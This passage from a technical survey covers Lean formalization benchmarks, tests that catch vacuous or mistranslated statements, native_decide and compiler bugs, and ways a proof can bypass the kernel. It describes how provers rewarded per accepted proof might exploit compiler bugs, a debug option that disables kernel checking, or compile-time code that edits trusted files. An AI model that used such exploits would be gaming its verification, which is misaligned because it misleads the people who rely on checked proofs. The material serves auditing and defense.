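AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds, and ByteDance's solver took 2 seconds for the 2025 geometry problem. Both times are counted from when the system received the formal version. Provers that work only in Lean have much more trouble with geometry. LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem in Lean-IMO-Bench, but only 2 of the 14 geometry problems.

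Combinatorics problems are often stories, which the translator has to turn into definitions. In Problem 5 of the 2024 olympiad, a snail tries to cross a board with hidden monsters. It returns to the top whenever it meets one, but remembers where that monster was. The solver must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. A Lean version must define the board, the legal positions of the monsters, a path, and a strategy that chooses the next path from what the snail has learned. The experts at DeepMind tried for a day without producing a correct version.

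The order of the quantifiers changes the answer. The problem requires one strategy that works for every arrangement of monsters. If the translator writes "for every arrangement there is a strategy", the strategy can depend on where the monsters are. There are 2,022 monsters and 2,023 columns, so one column is always free and the snail could walk straight down it. The answer would then be 1 attempt instead of 3. A prover that had to supply the answer itself would find 1 and prove it correctly.

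AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems in 2024. LEAP, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each took longest on Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam, which involves counting permutations. These results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the mathematics and how much from the encoding. Clumsy definitions make proofs longer, but Aristotle solved all eight combinatorics problems in the easier half of Lean-IMO-Bench, so the encoding isn't always a serious obstacle.

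### How much help a translation gives

A system that needs experts to rewrite the questions arguably hasn't taken the same test as the contestants. Translation takes skill, as the day spent on Problem 5 shows, and systems that do the translation themselves score much lower, as Ospanov and colleagues found on miniF2F.

Hubert and colleagues compare the Lean version with the translations that olympiad contestants receive in their own languages. A faithful statement contains no hint of the proof, and the judges had no objection. The comparison works well for algebra problems, where the formula in Lean closely follows the one on paper. It works less well for the snail problem, because a translator into Lean has to define what a strategy is and can't just write the equivalent word, as a French translator can with *stratégie*.

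Writing proofs in Lean is also harder for the prover than writing them in prose. On the easier half of Lean-IMO-Bench, human experts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.2% for its prose proofs. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in only 4.6% of its attempts to write a full proof in Lean, and did no better when it also received a correct prose proof to translate. For a model like this, a ready-made formal statement removes only a small part of the extra work.

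In a side experiment at the 2024 olympiad, DeepMind also ran its automatic translator on the contest problems. It produced correct formal versions of Problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof solved, so AlphaProof might well have achieved the same score without human translators.

A fully automatic entry would have been harder to trust, because the automatic translator didn't produce correct versions of Problems 3 and 5. If a faulty version had been easy to prove, the entry could have included a kernel-checked proof of it as a fifth or sixth solution. Someone would have had to read the Lean statement to find out that it was the wrong problem.

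## Finding false, vacuous and trivial statements

Large collections contain too many formal statements for experts to read each one closely, so maintainers rely partly on tests, which range from a single Lean command to reviews by several AI models. Each test detects only certain errors, so a statement that passes may still be wrong in other ways.

### Testing the hypotheses

One problem in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues concerns a quadratic f(x) = ax² + bx + c with positive integer coefficients. It assumes that f(p) = f(q) = 17 for two primes p < q, and that f(p + q) = 47. A simplified Lean theorem with these assumptions could look like this:

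```
theorem quad (a b c p q : ℤ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hp : 0 < p) (hpq : p < q)
    (h1 : a*p^2 + b*p + c = 17) (h2 : a*q^2 + b*q + c = 17)
    (h3 : a*(p + q)^2 + b*(p + q) + c = 47) : a*p*q = 30
```

The test that takes the least work is to try to derive False from the hypotheses, ignoring the conclusion. A derivation proves that the hypotheses contradict each other, but failing to find one is inconclusive. The test can succeed here. Since a and b are positive, f increases on the positive numbers, so f(p) is less than f(q). But `h1` and `h2` make both equal to 17, so the theorem is vacuous.

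The effort this test takes depends on the contradiction. The audit's vacuity checker tries the tactics `omega` and `simp`. `omega` handles only linear arithmetic, and this contradiction involves products such as a·p², so the checker would probably miss it. An AI prover should find it easily, but takes more compute.

Another test is to look for an object that satisfies all the hypotheses. Finding one proves that they are consistent, which a failed attempt to derive False can't do. A failed search is normally inconclusive, but in `quad` every term in `h2` is positive and the terms add up to 17, so all five numbers lie between 1 and 17. A computer can therefore try every combination and prove that none works. The mistake is requiring b to be positive. Without `hb`, the values a = 5, b = −25, c = 47, p = 2 and q = 3 satisfy all the remaining hypotheses, and a·p·q is indeed 30.

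The object also has to be typical, because some hypotheses hold only in a trivial case, as in the earlier example of an increasing sequence with aₙ = a₀.

A prover can show that a statement is false by proving the negation of the whole statement. This test misses the problem with `quad`. No numbers satisfy the hypotheses of `quad`, so the negation, which claims that some numbers satisfy them and have a·p·q ≠ 30, can't be proved. The test described earlier, which negates only the conclusion, detects the problem.

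### A wrong statement that passes all three tests

The ProofNet exercise on normal Sylow subgroups of groups with 312 elements, mentioned earlier, behaves differently:

```
theorem sylow_312 (G : Type) [Group G] [Fintype G]
    (hG : Fintype.card G = 312) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
```

Nobody can derive False from the hypotheses, because the integers modulo 312 form a group of order 312 and so satisfy them. The same group also passes the check that searches for an object satisfying the hypotheses. The theorem is true, so its negation has no proof, and negating only the conclusion gives a false statement.

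All three tests therefore find nothing, even though p = 1 makes the theorem trivial. Only a suspiciously short proof would reveal the problem. Requiring p to be prime wouldn't fix the statement, because the prime 5 doesn't divide 312, so the Sylow 5-subgroup contains only the identity and is automatically normal. The statement needs to require both that p is prime and that it divides 312.

A consistent hypothesis can also assume the hard part of a proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), on a result in quantum complexity theory, describes a stage when the project turned an unproved premise into an explicit hypothesis. Lean's list of the axioms a theorem depends on doesn't include its hypotheses, so the project relied on its other checks and on mathematical review to catch such assumptions.

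### Vacuity in hardware verification

Hardware engineers had the same problem in the 1990s. A model checker tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a finite model of a circuit. Suppose the property is "every request is eventually granted". If a mistake in the model prevents any requests from occurring, the property holds and the checker reports a pass.

Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh of IBM gave the original general definition of vacuity in 1997. A part of a formula affects the formula in a given model if replacing that part with some other formula changes whether the whole is true in that model. A formula passes vacuously if it is true in the model and contains a part that doesn't affect it. In the example, "eventually granted" doesn't affect the property, because the property stays true whatever replaces that part.

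A checker can detect a vacuous pass by replacing "eventually granted" with False. If the property still holds, no request ever occurs. The IBM team also generated "interesting witnesses", such as a run in which a request occurs and is granted. For a theorem, the corresponding checks are deriving False from the hypotheses and finding an object that satisfies them. The team reported that about 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the model of the surroundings.

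The definition is less useful for mathematics because it would also flag theorems with an unnecessary hypothesis, which are common and often harmless. Also, a model checker can decide vacuity because its model is finite, whereas a Lean theorem usually covers infinitely many cases.

### Searching for counterexamples

A counterexample search takes a statement and tries particular values. This problem from the audit asks for all positive integers k and n such that 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n², and the answer is k = 2, n = 4:

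```
theorem pairs (k n : ℕ) :
    0 < k ∧ 0 < n ∧ 7^k - 3^n ∣ k^4 + n^2 ↔ k = 2 ∧ n = 4
```

In Lean's natural numbers, 49 − 81 is 0 instead of −32. The theorem therefore fails at the intended answer, because −32 divides 32 but 0 doesn't.

Plausible, a testing library for Lean, generates random values, discards those that violate the hypotheses, and checks the conclusion for the rest. Quickcheck does random testing in Isabelle. A random tester could easily miss the only counterexample to `pairs`, which is (2, 4). If k and n were chosen uniformly from 0 to 100, 100 tries would have only about a 1% chance of hitting that pair. Trying every pair up to 10 would find it immediately. The counterexample checker that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote tries every value in small ranges such as −10 to 10.

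A tester must also be able to compute whether the conclusion holds for the chosen values. One FormalMATH statement claims that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, with a and b positive. Natural-number subtraction makes the second expression at least 5, so the claim fails for 2, which is 1² + 1. But a tester that only tries values of b can't show this, because there are infinitely many to rule out, so someone has to prove that none works.

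Isabelle's Nitpick searches for finite structures instead. It translates the statement into a problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. Nitpick can find a small group or graph that violates a claim, but not a counterexample that has to be infinite. For example, "every one-to-one function from a set to itself reaches every element" holds for all finite sets but fails for the natural numbers, where n ↦ n + 1 never reaches 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a similar tool for Lean, Chako, but note that Lean's richer types make such searches difficult.

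### Small tests for definitions

If a definition is wrong, a statement that uses it can look perfect. The remedy is to prove simple facts about the definition first, as contributors to Formal Conjectures do. Suppose someone wants to define perfect sets, which are closed sets without isolated points:

```
def IsPerfect (s : Set ℝ) : Prop :=
  IsClosed s ∧ s = {x | ClusterPt x (𝓟 s)}
```

This looks like a common textbook definition, by which a set is perfect if it is closed and equals its set of cluster points. But Mathlib's `ClusterPt` also counts isolated points of the set, so every closed set satisfies the definition. Two small facts would be worth testing:

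```
example : IsPerfect (Set.Icc 0 1)
example : ¬ IsPerfect {0}
```

The first fact, that the interval from 0 to 1 is perfect, can be proved. The second, that {0} is not perfect, should also be true, but it can't be proved because this definition makes {0} perfect. Only the negative test reveals the mistake. Such tests take little work once someone has chosen the examples, but they miss every error that doesn't affect those examples.

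### Asking a judge

None of these tests takes the original problem as input. A judge, usually a language model, can compare the problem with the Lean statement. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) does this in two ways. The judge compares the textbook passage with the Lean text in one, and with a back-translation of the Lean text into prose in the other. Ospanov and colleagues tried the second method on Herald's translations.

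Back-translation makes the comparison easier, but it can hide the error. A natural translation of `pairs` would restate the original problem, that 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n² exactly when k = 2 and n = 4. It would not show that the subtraction stops at 0. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives a faithful Lean version of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set K has a maximum, including the hypothesis that K is not empty. Without that hypothesis the theorem is false, but a back-translation might sound just as familiar.

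The judge also needs an independent source to compare the formal statement with. For one corpus in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, the "textbook" prose for 1,834 of 1,864 entries was the translation system's own description of its output, so agreement mostly showed that the system was consistent with itself.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how well models find errors by asking them about six types of error in each of 92 labeled problems, for a total of 552 decisions. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its warnings were correct. GPT-5.2 found 91%, with 24% of its warnings correct. The models did best on wrong definitions and missing or extra conditions, and worst on mistranslations such as contradictory premises.

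Sonnet's overall accuracy was 68%. The published rates imply that only about 15% of the 552 decisions involved a real error, so a judge that always answered "no error" would have been right about 85% of the time without finding any errors. A judge like Sonnet is therefore more useful for choosing which statements a person should read than for approving them. The Sonnet run cost about 15 cents per problem. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

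Reported accuracy can also be too high. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) finalized its judge's prompt after measuring the judge's agreement with human labels, so the agreement rates come from data that could have been used to improve the prompt. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) cites evidence that judges trained on the output of older translation models are less accurate on the output of newer ones. On miniF2F, as described earlier, an automated judge accepted far more of Herald's translations than human experts did.

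Some evaluations let the judge express doubt or require several verdicts. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the prose problem and the Lean statement, and lets them answer "uncertain" if a definition or diagram is missing. *AIProver* (2026) accepts a statement only if all four verdicts are favorable. Requiring all four reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. If each verdict independently rejected 10% of good statements, four would reject about 34%.

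Verdicts from similar models aren't independent, though. *M2F* (2026) describes a system that translates whole textbooks into Lean and uses model reviewers only for triage, because they may miss the same errors as the translator. A human expert checked every textbook statement in its main comparison. Even a correct rejection may be of limited help to that expert, because such filters don't identify which part of the statement is wrong (*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, 2026).

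Proving a formal statement adds little evidence that it is faithful to the original problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 proved statements and estimated that only about 43% captured the original problem. For a problem with the answer 129, one statement claimed only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. This statement is true and has no hypotheses that could contradict each other, so the tests for falsehood and vacuity would miss it. The 43% is a rough estimate because one person audited 45 examples, and only six of them came from the largest category.

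### Comparing two formalizations

If two people or systems translate the same problem independently, a prover can try to show that each version implies the other. This check can take little compute, but it requires a second formalization. At least one version is wrong if the two differ in meaning, but equivalent versions may still share a mistake, such as forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0.

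Ordinary logical equivalence is too weak for this comparison. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two theorems, that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational. Mathlib proves both, so each implies the other by a proof that ignores the assumption and proves the conclusion directly. A stronger prover can do this for more pairs of unrelated theorems, so the test gets worse as provers improve.

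An earlier method, BEq, assumes one statement and tries to prove the other, first with a library search and then with a language model limited to eleven tactics. BEq+ replaces the language model with fixed strategies. Both methods look for the assumed statement's name in the proof to check that the proof uses it, but a proof can mention a statement without needing it.

SemantEq instead defines the steps that may turn one statement into another:

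- rearranging the logic, for example by changing the order of hypotheses;
- rewriting with an equation or equivalence from the library;
- changing variables, for example by putting a particular value in place of a variable;
- weakening a statement, for example by dropping one half of "A and B".

A chain of such steps must lead from each statement to the other. The program inspects the proof term to check whether the proof uses the assumed statement.

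On 1,303 pairs of Lean statements, with labels revised by its authors, SemantEq's search recognized 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and accepted none of the pairs labeled as different. BEq+ recognized 61.8% and accepted 10 pairs labeled as different. With the published labels, SemantEq recognizes 51.4% of the equivalent pairs and still does better than BEq+.

In another experiment, a language model wrote the equivalence proofs. With two of the four prompts, it proved both directions for about two in five of the pairs that weren't equivalent in meaning. SemantEq's audit rejected all 104 such pairs. With the best prompt, SemantEq accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for the search without a model.

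Li and colleagues acknowledge that a translation with the same mistake as the reference still passes. A rejection doesn't prove that two statements differ either, since about a third of the equivalent pairs in the first experiment were rejected.

### ProofGate's audit of released proofs

Some projects combine several of these tests. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2026) lists the axioms behind each proof, scans the proof for banned tactics, looks for counterexamples or a proof of the negation, and scores how well the Lean statement matches the prose.

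An audit covered the axioms used in 635 miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None of the proofs contained `sorry`. All the DeepSeek proofs used only the standard axioms, as did 186 of the Kimina proofs. The other 11 used `native_decide`, a form of compiled evaluation. The files that Goedel-Prover-V2's developers had released as its miniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, so its proofs could not be audited.

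The statements did worse than the proofs. On the DeepSeek test problems, the matching score flagged 15.2% of statements as misaligned. Yang and colleagues note that this is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate experts found in an earlier study, ReForm. But two methods can flag the same share of statements but different ones. The score comes from Sentence-BERT, a model that measures how similar two texts are, and a swapped quantifier or a missing condition may barely change it.

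A negation test can't add much to an audit of accepted proofs, because if a theorem has a valid proof, its negation has none unless Lean is inconsistent. Negating only the conclusion could still reveal a vacuous theorem.

ProofGate combines its checks into one number, so a low score doesn't show whether the problem is in the proofs or the statements. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) assesses the two separately. Its tool, LeanTrail, audits the proofs with a fixed program and uses a language model only to decide whether a Lean statement matches the one in the paper being formalized.

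### The OpenFrontiers review

In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) prepared 200 Lean statements of research problems, 110 solved during 2026 and 90 still open. They took 93 statements unchanged from Formal Conjectures, adapted 47 and wrote 60 new ones. Automated tactics such as `simp` and `omega` then failed to prove or refute any of the 200 statements.

Two AI reviewers examined each statement separately, and it had to pass both reviews. One reviewer compared it clause by clause with the source. The other looked for a loophole in the formalization that made it easy to prove or refute. The second review could catch statements like `sylow_312`, which the vacuity and negation tests miss.

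The process repaired 22 statements, two of them twice. At the end, both reviewers fully approved 139 statements. Another 38 had one minor problem and 23 had two, but neither reviewer found a problem that had to be fixed.

These verdicts don't give an error rate, because AI agents also helped write the statements and may have made the same mistakes as the reviewers. Yao and colleagues got more independent evidence by obtaining Lean proofs for 50 of the solved problems, with the correct answers filled into the statements. The proofs show that those 50 statements are true, but some could still be too easy. The benchmark's rules also require a review whenever a prover appears to solve an open problem, because a mistake in the statement is more likely than a real solution.

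An earlier review of the candidates rejected Vaught's conjecture, a problem in logic about how many countable models a theory can have. The version in Formal Conjectures was about the size of the collection of models, and followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Noticing this took knowledge of set theory. Lean's standard axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, so automated tactics couldn't use it to prove the statement, and nobody could disprove the statement, because a disproof would also refute the hypothesis.

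### What these tests cannot decide

A search that finds no error may have been too weak, and better software cannot remove this doubt completely. For example, a theorem about an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes is vacuous exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. No algorithm can decide for every theorem whether its hypotheses can hold. A hypothesis can be a polynomial equation, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in integers.

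Even a perfect test for contradictions couldn't show whether a formal statement matches what the author meant. `sylow_312` mistranslates the textbook exercise, but it would correctly translate an exercise that allowed any natural number p. The Lean text would be the same in both cases, so a test that receives only that text can't distinguish them. A judge that also receives the source can, but only if the source is right, and the 1969 paper behind Erdős Problem 918 was wrong.

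## Added axioms and compiled evaluation in Lean

Even when a Lean theorem matches its source exactly, its proof can rely on unproved assumptions. Besides leaving a `sorry`, a prover can introduce one by declaring an axiom or by accepting the output of a compiled program. The kernel allows both, so readers have to check separately what a proof assumes.

### What an added axiom does to a theorem

This example declares Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom and then uses it:

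```
axiom goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n

theorem hundred : ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 100 :=
  goldbach 100 (by norm_num) (by decide)
```

The kernel accepts the theorem after checking that `goldbach`, applied to 100 and to proofs that 100 is even and greater than 2, has the type of `hundred`. But the proof shows only that if Goldbach's conjecture is true, 100 is a sum of two primes. The theorem can be proved without the axiom, because 100 = 3 + 97 and both 3 and 97 are prime.

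Lean's documentation suggests using axioms in this way to explore an idea's consequences before taking the time to prove it. But the axiom may be false. For example, the ProverBench axiom about linear functions, mentioned earlier, implies 0 = 3 when applied to the zero function. Lean can also prove that 0 is not 3, and the two results together prove False and therefore any statement.

Two axioms can also be harmless separately but contradictory together, and Lean doesn't check for this. For example, Lean's standard axioms leave the continuum hypothesis undecided, so a user could safely add either the hypothesis or its negation, but adding both makes every statement provable.

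### What the list of axioms leaves out

The command `#print axioms hundred` prints a list that includes `goldbach`, and moving the axiom to an imported file wouldn't hide it.

However, the list gives only names. An axiom called `small_lemma` could state anything, so a reader has to look up its statement and judge whether it is true. The list also doesn't show whether the theorem could be proved without the axiom. `hundred` has an easy proof without `goldbach`, but its list would look the same if nobody could prove it any other way.

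A clean axiom list is no evidence that the statement is right, either. The vacuous theorem `min_period`, discussed earlier, has a proof that uses no axioms, because the contradiction is in its hypotheses.

### Three ways to prove a fact by computation

An algorithm can settle some statements, such as whether two given numbers are equal. Lean calls these statements decidable and attaches to each a program that returns either a proof of the statement or a proof of its negation. Users can run that program in three ways:

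```
def sumTo : ℕ → ℕ
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => sumTo n + (n + 1)

example : sumTo 10 = 55 := by decide
example : sumTo 10 = 55 := by decide +kernel
example : sumTo 10 = 55 := by native_decide
```

With plain `decide`, the elaborator does the calculation first. It expands `sumTo 10` to `sumTo 9 + 10`, then `sumTo 9` to `sumTo 8 + 9`, and so on down to `sumTo 0`, which is 0. It adds the numbers, compares the total with 55 and gets "true". It then gives the kernel a short proof term that has the right type only if the calculation comes out true, so the kernel repeats the calculation to check the term. A mistake by the elaborator therefore can't get a false statement accepted.

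The elaborator can also get stuck on definitions marked to prevent unfolding, and on some recursive functions that can't be evaluated without also simplifying the proof that the recursion ends. With `decide +kernel`, Lean skips the elaborator's calculation, and the kernel does the calculation once. The kernel ignores the marks, but it can still get stuck on the recursive functions.

Both commands depend on the kernel, including its arithmetic. The kernel uses GMP, a well-tested library for large numbers, to compute with natural numbers. Mario Carneiro explained in Voss's *Trusting native_decide* (2025), a forum thread, that an identical copy of the natural numbers under another name would be extremely slow, because the kernel would have to count in ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in older versions can make Lean produce incorrect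 results in rare cases.

With `native_decide`, Lean compiles a program that checks whether `sumTo 10` equals 55, then runs it. If the program returns true, Lean adds an axiom stating that result, as the documentation of the function `nativeEqTrue` describes. The kernel checks that the theorem follows from the axiom but doesn't do the addition itself.

| Command | What does the calculation | What has to be correct |
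|---|---|---|
| `decide` | The elaborator, then the kernel | The kernel |
| `decide +kernel` | The kernel | The kernel |
| `native_decide` | A compiled program | The kernel, the compiler, Lean's runtime library and every replacement function the program uses |

### Functions with two definitions

Replacement functions exist because the definition that is easiest to reason about is often slow to run. Lean programmers can therefore tell the compiler to use something else:

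- `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function.
- `extern` substitutes a function written outside Lean, usually in C.
- `csimp` substitutes another Lean function, but only after someone has proved that the two are equal.

Most replacements are sensible. For example, Lean 4.34.0 redefined "and", "or" and "not" in a form that the kernel can evaluate much faster. The compiler doesn't support that form, so a `csimp` rule makes it use the old definitions.

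`implemented_by` and `extern` require no proof. In Cheval's forum thread *Type theory of lean 4* (2022), Carneiro compared `implemented_by` to adding an axiom because it is as easy to use and as powerful. `csimp` does require a proof that the functions are equal, but that proof may rely on `sorry`. Anyone can add replacements in a library, so in *ofReduceBool and all that* (2025) Carneiro described users of compiled evaluation as trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler".

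If a function's compiled version disagrees with its logical definition, a user can prove a contradiction. Suppose the definition gives 0 for some input and the compiled version gives 1. The user can prove through the kernel that the value is 0, use `native_decide` to assert that it is 1, and combine the two results to get 0 = 1.

The compiler can cause the same problem even when the user supplies no replacement. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, reported a case involving 64-bit integers, which wrap around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. Converting 2⁶⁴ to such an integer gives 0, and subtracting 1 should give the largest value, 2⁶⁴ − 1. The kernel calculated this correctly, but the compiled program returned 1. A developer announced a fix less than five hours later. In *Miscompilation (incorrect code) in new compiler* (2025), Pîrlea described another bug, in which a function's behaviour depended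 on whether Lean had also compiled a similar function.

Programs that read from the outside world are another source of contradictions. In Lean's logic, a function has one value for each input, but a compiled program that reads random numbers from the operating system can return a different value each time. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, used this to prove False. The proof needed two runs to return opposite answers in a particular order, so it worked about one time in four.

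### The string-slicing bug

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a few lines of Lean that the editor marked with its usual check marks. Anthropic had recently announced a 13-million-line formalization of the theorem. The short version exploited a mismatch between the two definitions of `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that returns part of a string.

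Strings are a natural place for such a bug because, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Strings*, Lean has a logical model of strings as sequences of bytes and separate optimized code for running programs. Trail of Bits asked for a one-byte slice at a huge position, far beyond the end of the string. The logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Lean's ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the slice was empty, while `native_decide` asserted that it contained text. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

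The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits found it while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review skill. The function could also read memory that the program had already released. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the Lean team merged it within about three hours of the report. Another contributor corrected the disagreement five days after the report. Both fixes are in Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September 2026.

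The kernel evaluated the slice correctly and the compiled code gave the wrong answer, so this was not a kernel bug. The same release also closed three ways to prove False without compiled evaluation, and The Lean Language Reference lists those separately. The difference matters when checking a proof, because `#print axioms` exposed the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by listing `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` in addition to the three standard axioms.

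### How Lean records compiled evaluation

Older descriptions of `native_decide` mention different axioms. Up to version 4.28, a proof contained the calculation and a general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. The kernel ran the compiled program while checking the proof, and the axiom let it accept whatever value the program returned. The list of axioms showed `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler` for every calculation.

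Lean's list of the axioms a proof depends on was not always complete. Carneiro's 2023 proof of `False` used the kernel's link to compiled code directly, without `Lean.ofReduceBool`, and Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms. Because of a separate bug, `#print axioms` didn't follow references from one axiom to another, so it could omit `Lean.trustCompiler` from the list for a `native_decide` proof. The Lean Language Reference records the fix.

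Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each calculation. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced the change and explained that the tactic now runs the program itself and asserts the result, so the kernel no longer has to call compiled code. Users can click the axiom's name in the editor to find the tactic that created it.

The new axioms assume much less than `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which covered every calculation, so a single disagreement anywhere in the compiler or the libraries made it contradictory. The axiom for `sumTo 10 = 55` asserts only that result, which is true even if the compiler gets other calculations wrong. The axiom's name still doesn't show which replacement functions the program used.

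The change can also break old audit scripts. A script that searches for `Lean.trustCompiler` would not have flagged the Trail of Bits proof. One that accepts only the three standard axiom names would have rejected it, and would also reject `native_decide` proofs from older versions of Lean and proofs that use a user-added axiom with an innocent-looking name.

Rocq and Isabelle handle compiled evaluation differently from Lean. Rocq's `native_compute` compiles an expression through OCaml and runs it as part of the kernel's own check. Users can't substitute an unproved function, as they can with Lean's `implemented_by`, but Rocq's command for listing assumptions doesn't show that a proof used compiled code. Isabelle's `eval` method generates and runs ML code, then marks the theorem as depending on an "oracle", a result from outside the kernel's rules. Later theorems that use the result inherit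 the mark, much as Lean theorems inherit axioms.

### Speed and trust

The main argument for `native_decide` is speed. The kernel evaluates an expression by rewriting it step by step, while a compiled program runs directly on the processor. Lean's manual describes compiled evaluation as potentially much more efficient but gives no timings.

For some theorems, the calculation is too large for the kernel. In Cheval's thread, Carneiro cited the original proof of the four-colour theorem as an example and thought compiled evaluation was a good way to bring such results into a formal system. Kevin Buzzard pointed out that mathematicians already accept much less rigorous checking. By his account, the proof that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes combines hundreds of pages of mathematics for numbers above 10³⁰ with custom code for the rest, and perhaps only one person ever ran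 or read that code. Ulrik Buchholtz argued that a Lean proof with compiled evaluation would be far more reliable than such a proof.

Another participant, Mac, defended it for software verification, where it can give quick proofs about small pieces of code that are hard to reason about in Lean.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, was much less keen and deeply regretted adding the feature. He had intended it for users who don't mind trusting a lot of code with many bugs. GMP is heavily tested and other libraries could replace it, but there was only one Lean compiler, and verifying it was infeasible at the time. He feared that someone would announce an important theorem whose proof depended on a compiler bug.

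De Moura did accept compiled evaluation for experiments and for software projects in which nobody is adversarial. Buchholtz's comparison also assumes honest authors, since a mathematician who writes custom code isn't looking for a bug that makes it print "yes". A prover that gets a reward for every accepted proof may find such bugs by trial and error, even if nobody intends it to. In Jason Rute's *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (2025), Cameron Zwarich, who was working on the compiler, explained that he therefore wanted to start with the bugs that training against Mathlib was likely to hit. Rute thought faulty uses of `implemented_by` were the most likely real cases, but noted that developers fix them as soon as someone finds them.

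In Voss's thread, Rute suggested two ways to reduce the need for `native_decide`. One is to use it for a first draft and replace it later with a more trustworthy proof. The other is a faster tactic for common calculations that would still produce proofs for the kernel to check.

### Policies of libraries and checkers

De Moura and Carneiro agreed in 2022 that Mathlib should ban compiled evaluation, although Carneiro would have allowed a clearly marked folder for theorems that need it. Rothgang (2025) noted in *Linter for native_decide* that Mathlib's automatic checks still didn't enforce a ban, and wrote a check that warns about the `native_decide` tactic. Such a check has to recognize several spellings, since `decide +native` does the same thing. Eric Wieser preferred to check axioms across the whole library, which catches every spelling.

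Mathlib's daily run of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, checks axioms against a permitted list. In *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, Hanson (2026) found `Lean.trustCompiler` on that list. Despite this apparent gap, the check would still have caught a `native_decide` proof made with the Lean versions of that time, because `Lean.ofReduceBool` wasn't on the list.

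Independent checkers have a practical reason to reject proofs that use compiled evaluation. Up to Lean 4.28, they couldn't check such proofs at all because they had no access to the compiler. With the newer axioms, they can check the rest of the proof, but they still have to accept the computed result without checking it.

The proof checker from the company Axiom Math rejects `native_decide` unless the user permits the axioms it relies on. A separate option, off by default, allows `bv_decide`, a tactic that uses compiled code to check a SAT solver's answer. Another option lets a solution use axioms declared in a benchmark problem's statement. The solution must declare each one again with the same name and type, so a prover can't change what the problem assumes.

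These policies can change a prover's score. A checker that disallows compiled evaluation would reject 5.6% of the Kimina-Prover proofs in the ProofGate audit described earlier. Those theorems may all be true, and changing only the command to `decide +kernel` might be enough to prove some of them.

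## Proofs that never reached the kernel, and checkers for untrusted proofs

Lean keeps a record, called the environment, of the definitions and theorems it has accepted. Listing a theorem's axioms is informative only if the kernel checked the theorem before it was added to the environment. But other parts of Lean can also write to the environment, and they control which messages the user sees. So a file can compile without errors even if the kernel never checked the theorem, or checked a different one.

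### Ways around the kernel

The simplest failure is a missing error message. When a proof contains an error, Lean may leave the theorem out of the environment, and it should print an error message. If a bug suppresses that message, the user sees a clean compilation, and nobody notices that the theorem is missing until a later line refers to it.

A program in the file can also use Lean's low-level functions to put a theorem into the environment without sending it to the kernel, and later proofs can then rely on that theorem. A debugging option that switches off the kernel's check has the same effect. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) thought that a model that discovered this option during training would soon produce only proofs that use it.

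Altered notation is different because the kernel checks the proof correctly. Rute's example makes `+` between natural numbers mean multiplication, then states that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts this, since 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's commands for displaying a theorem still print 1 + 0 = 0, so even a careful reader of the output could miss the change. David Xu, a Lean Zulip user, similarly redefined the square-root function to return its input, after which √2 = 2 has a one-word proof.

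The most serious attacks use the code that Lean runs while it compiles a file. This code could edit the file containing the trusted statement. Niels Voss pointed out in Rute's thread that it could even change the Lean installation to always accept certain proofs. It could also corrupt the compiled `.olean` file, which some checkers load straight into memory.

### The apply? proofs of DeepSeek-Prover-V2

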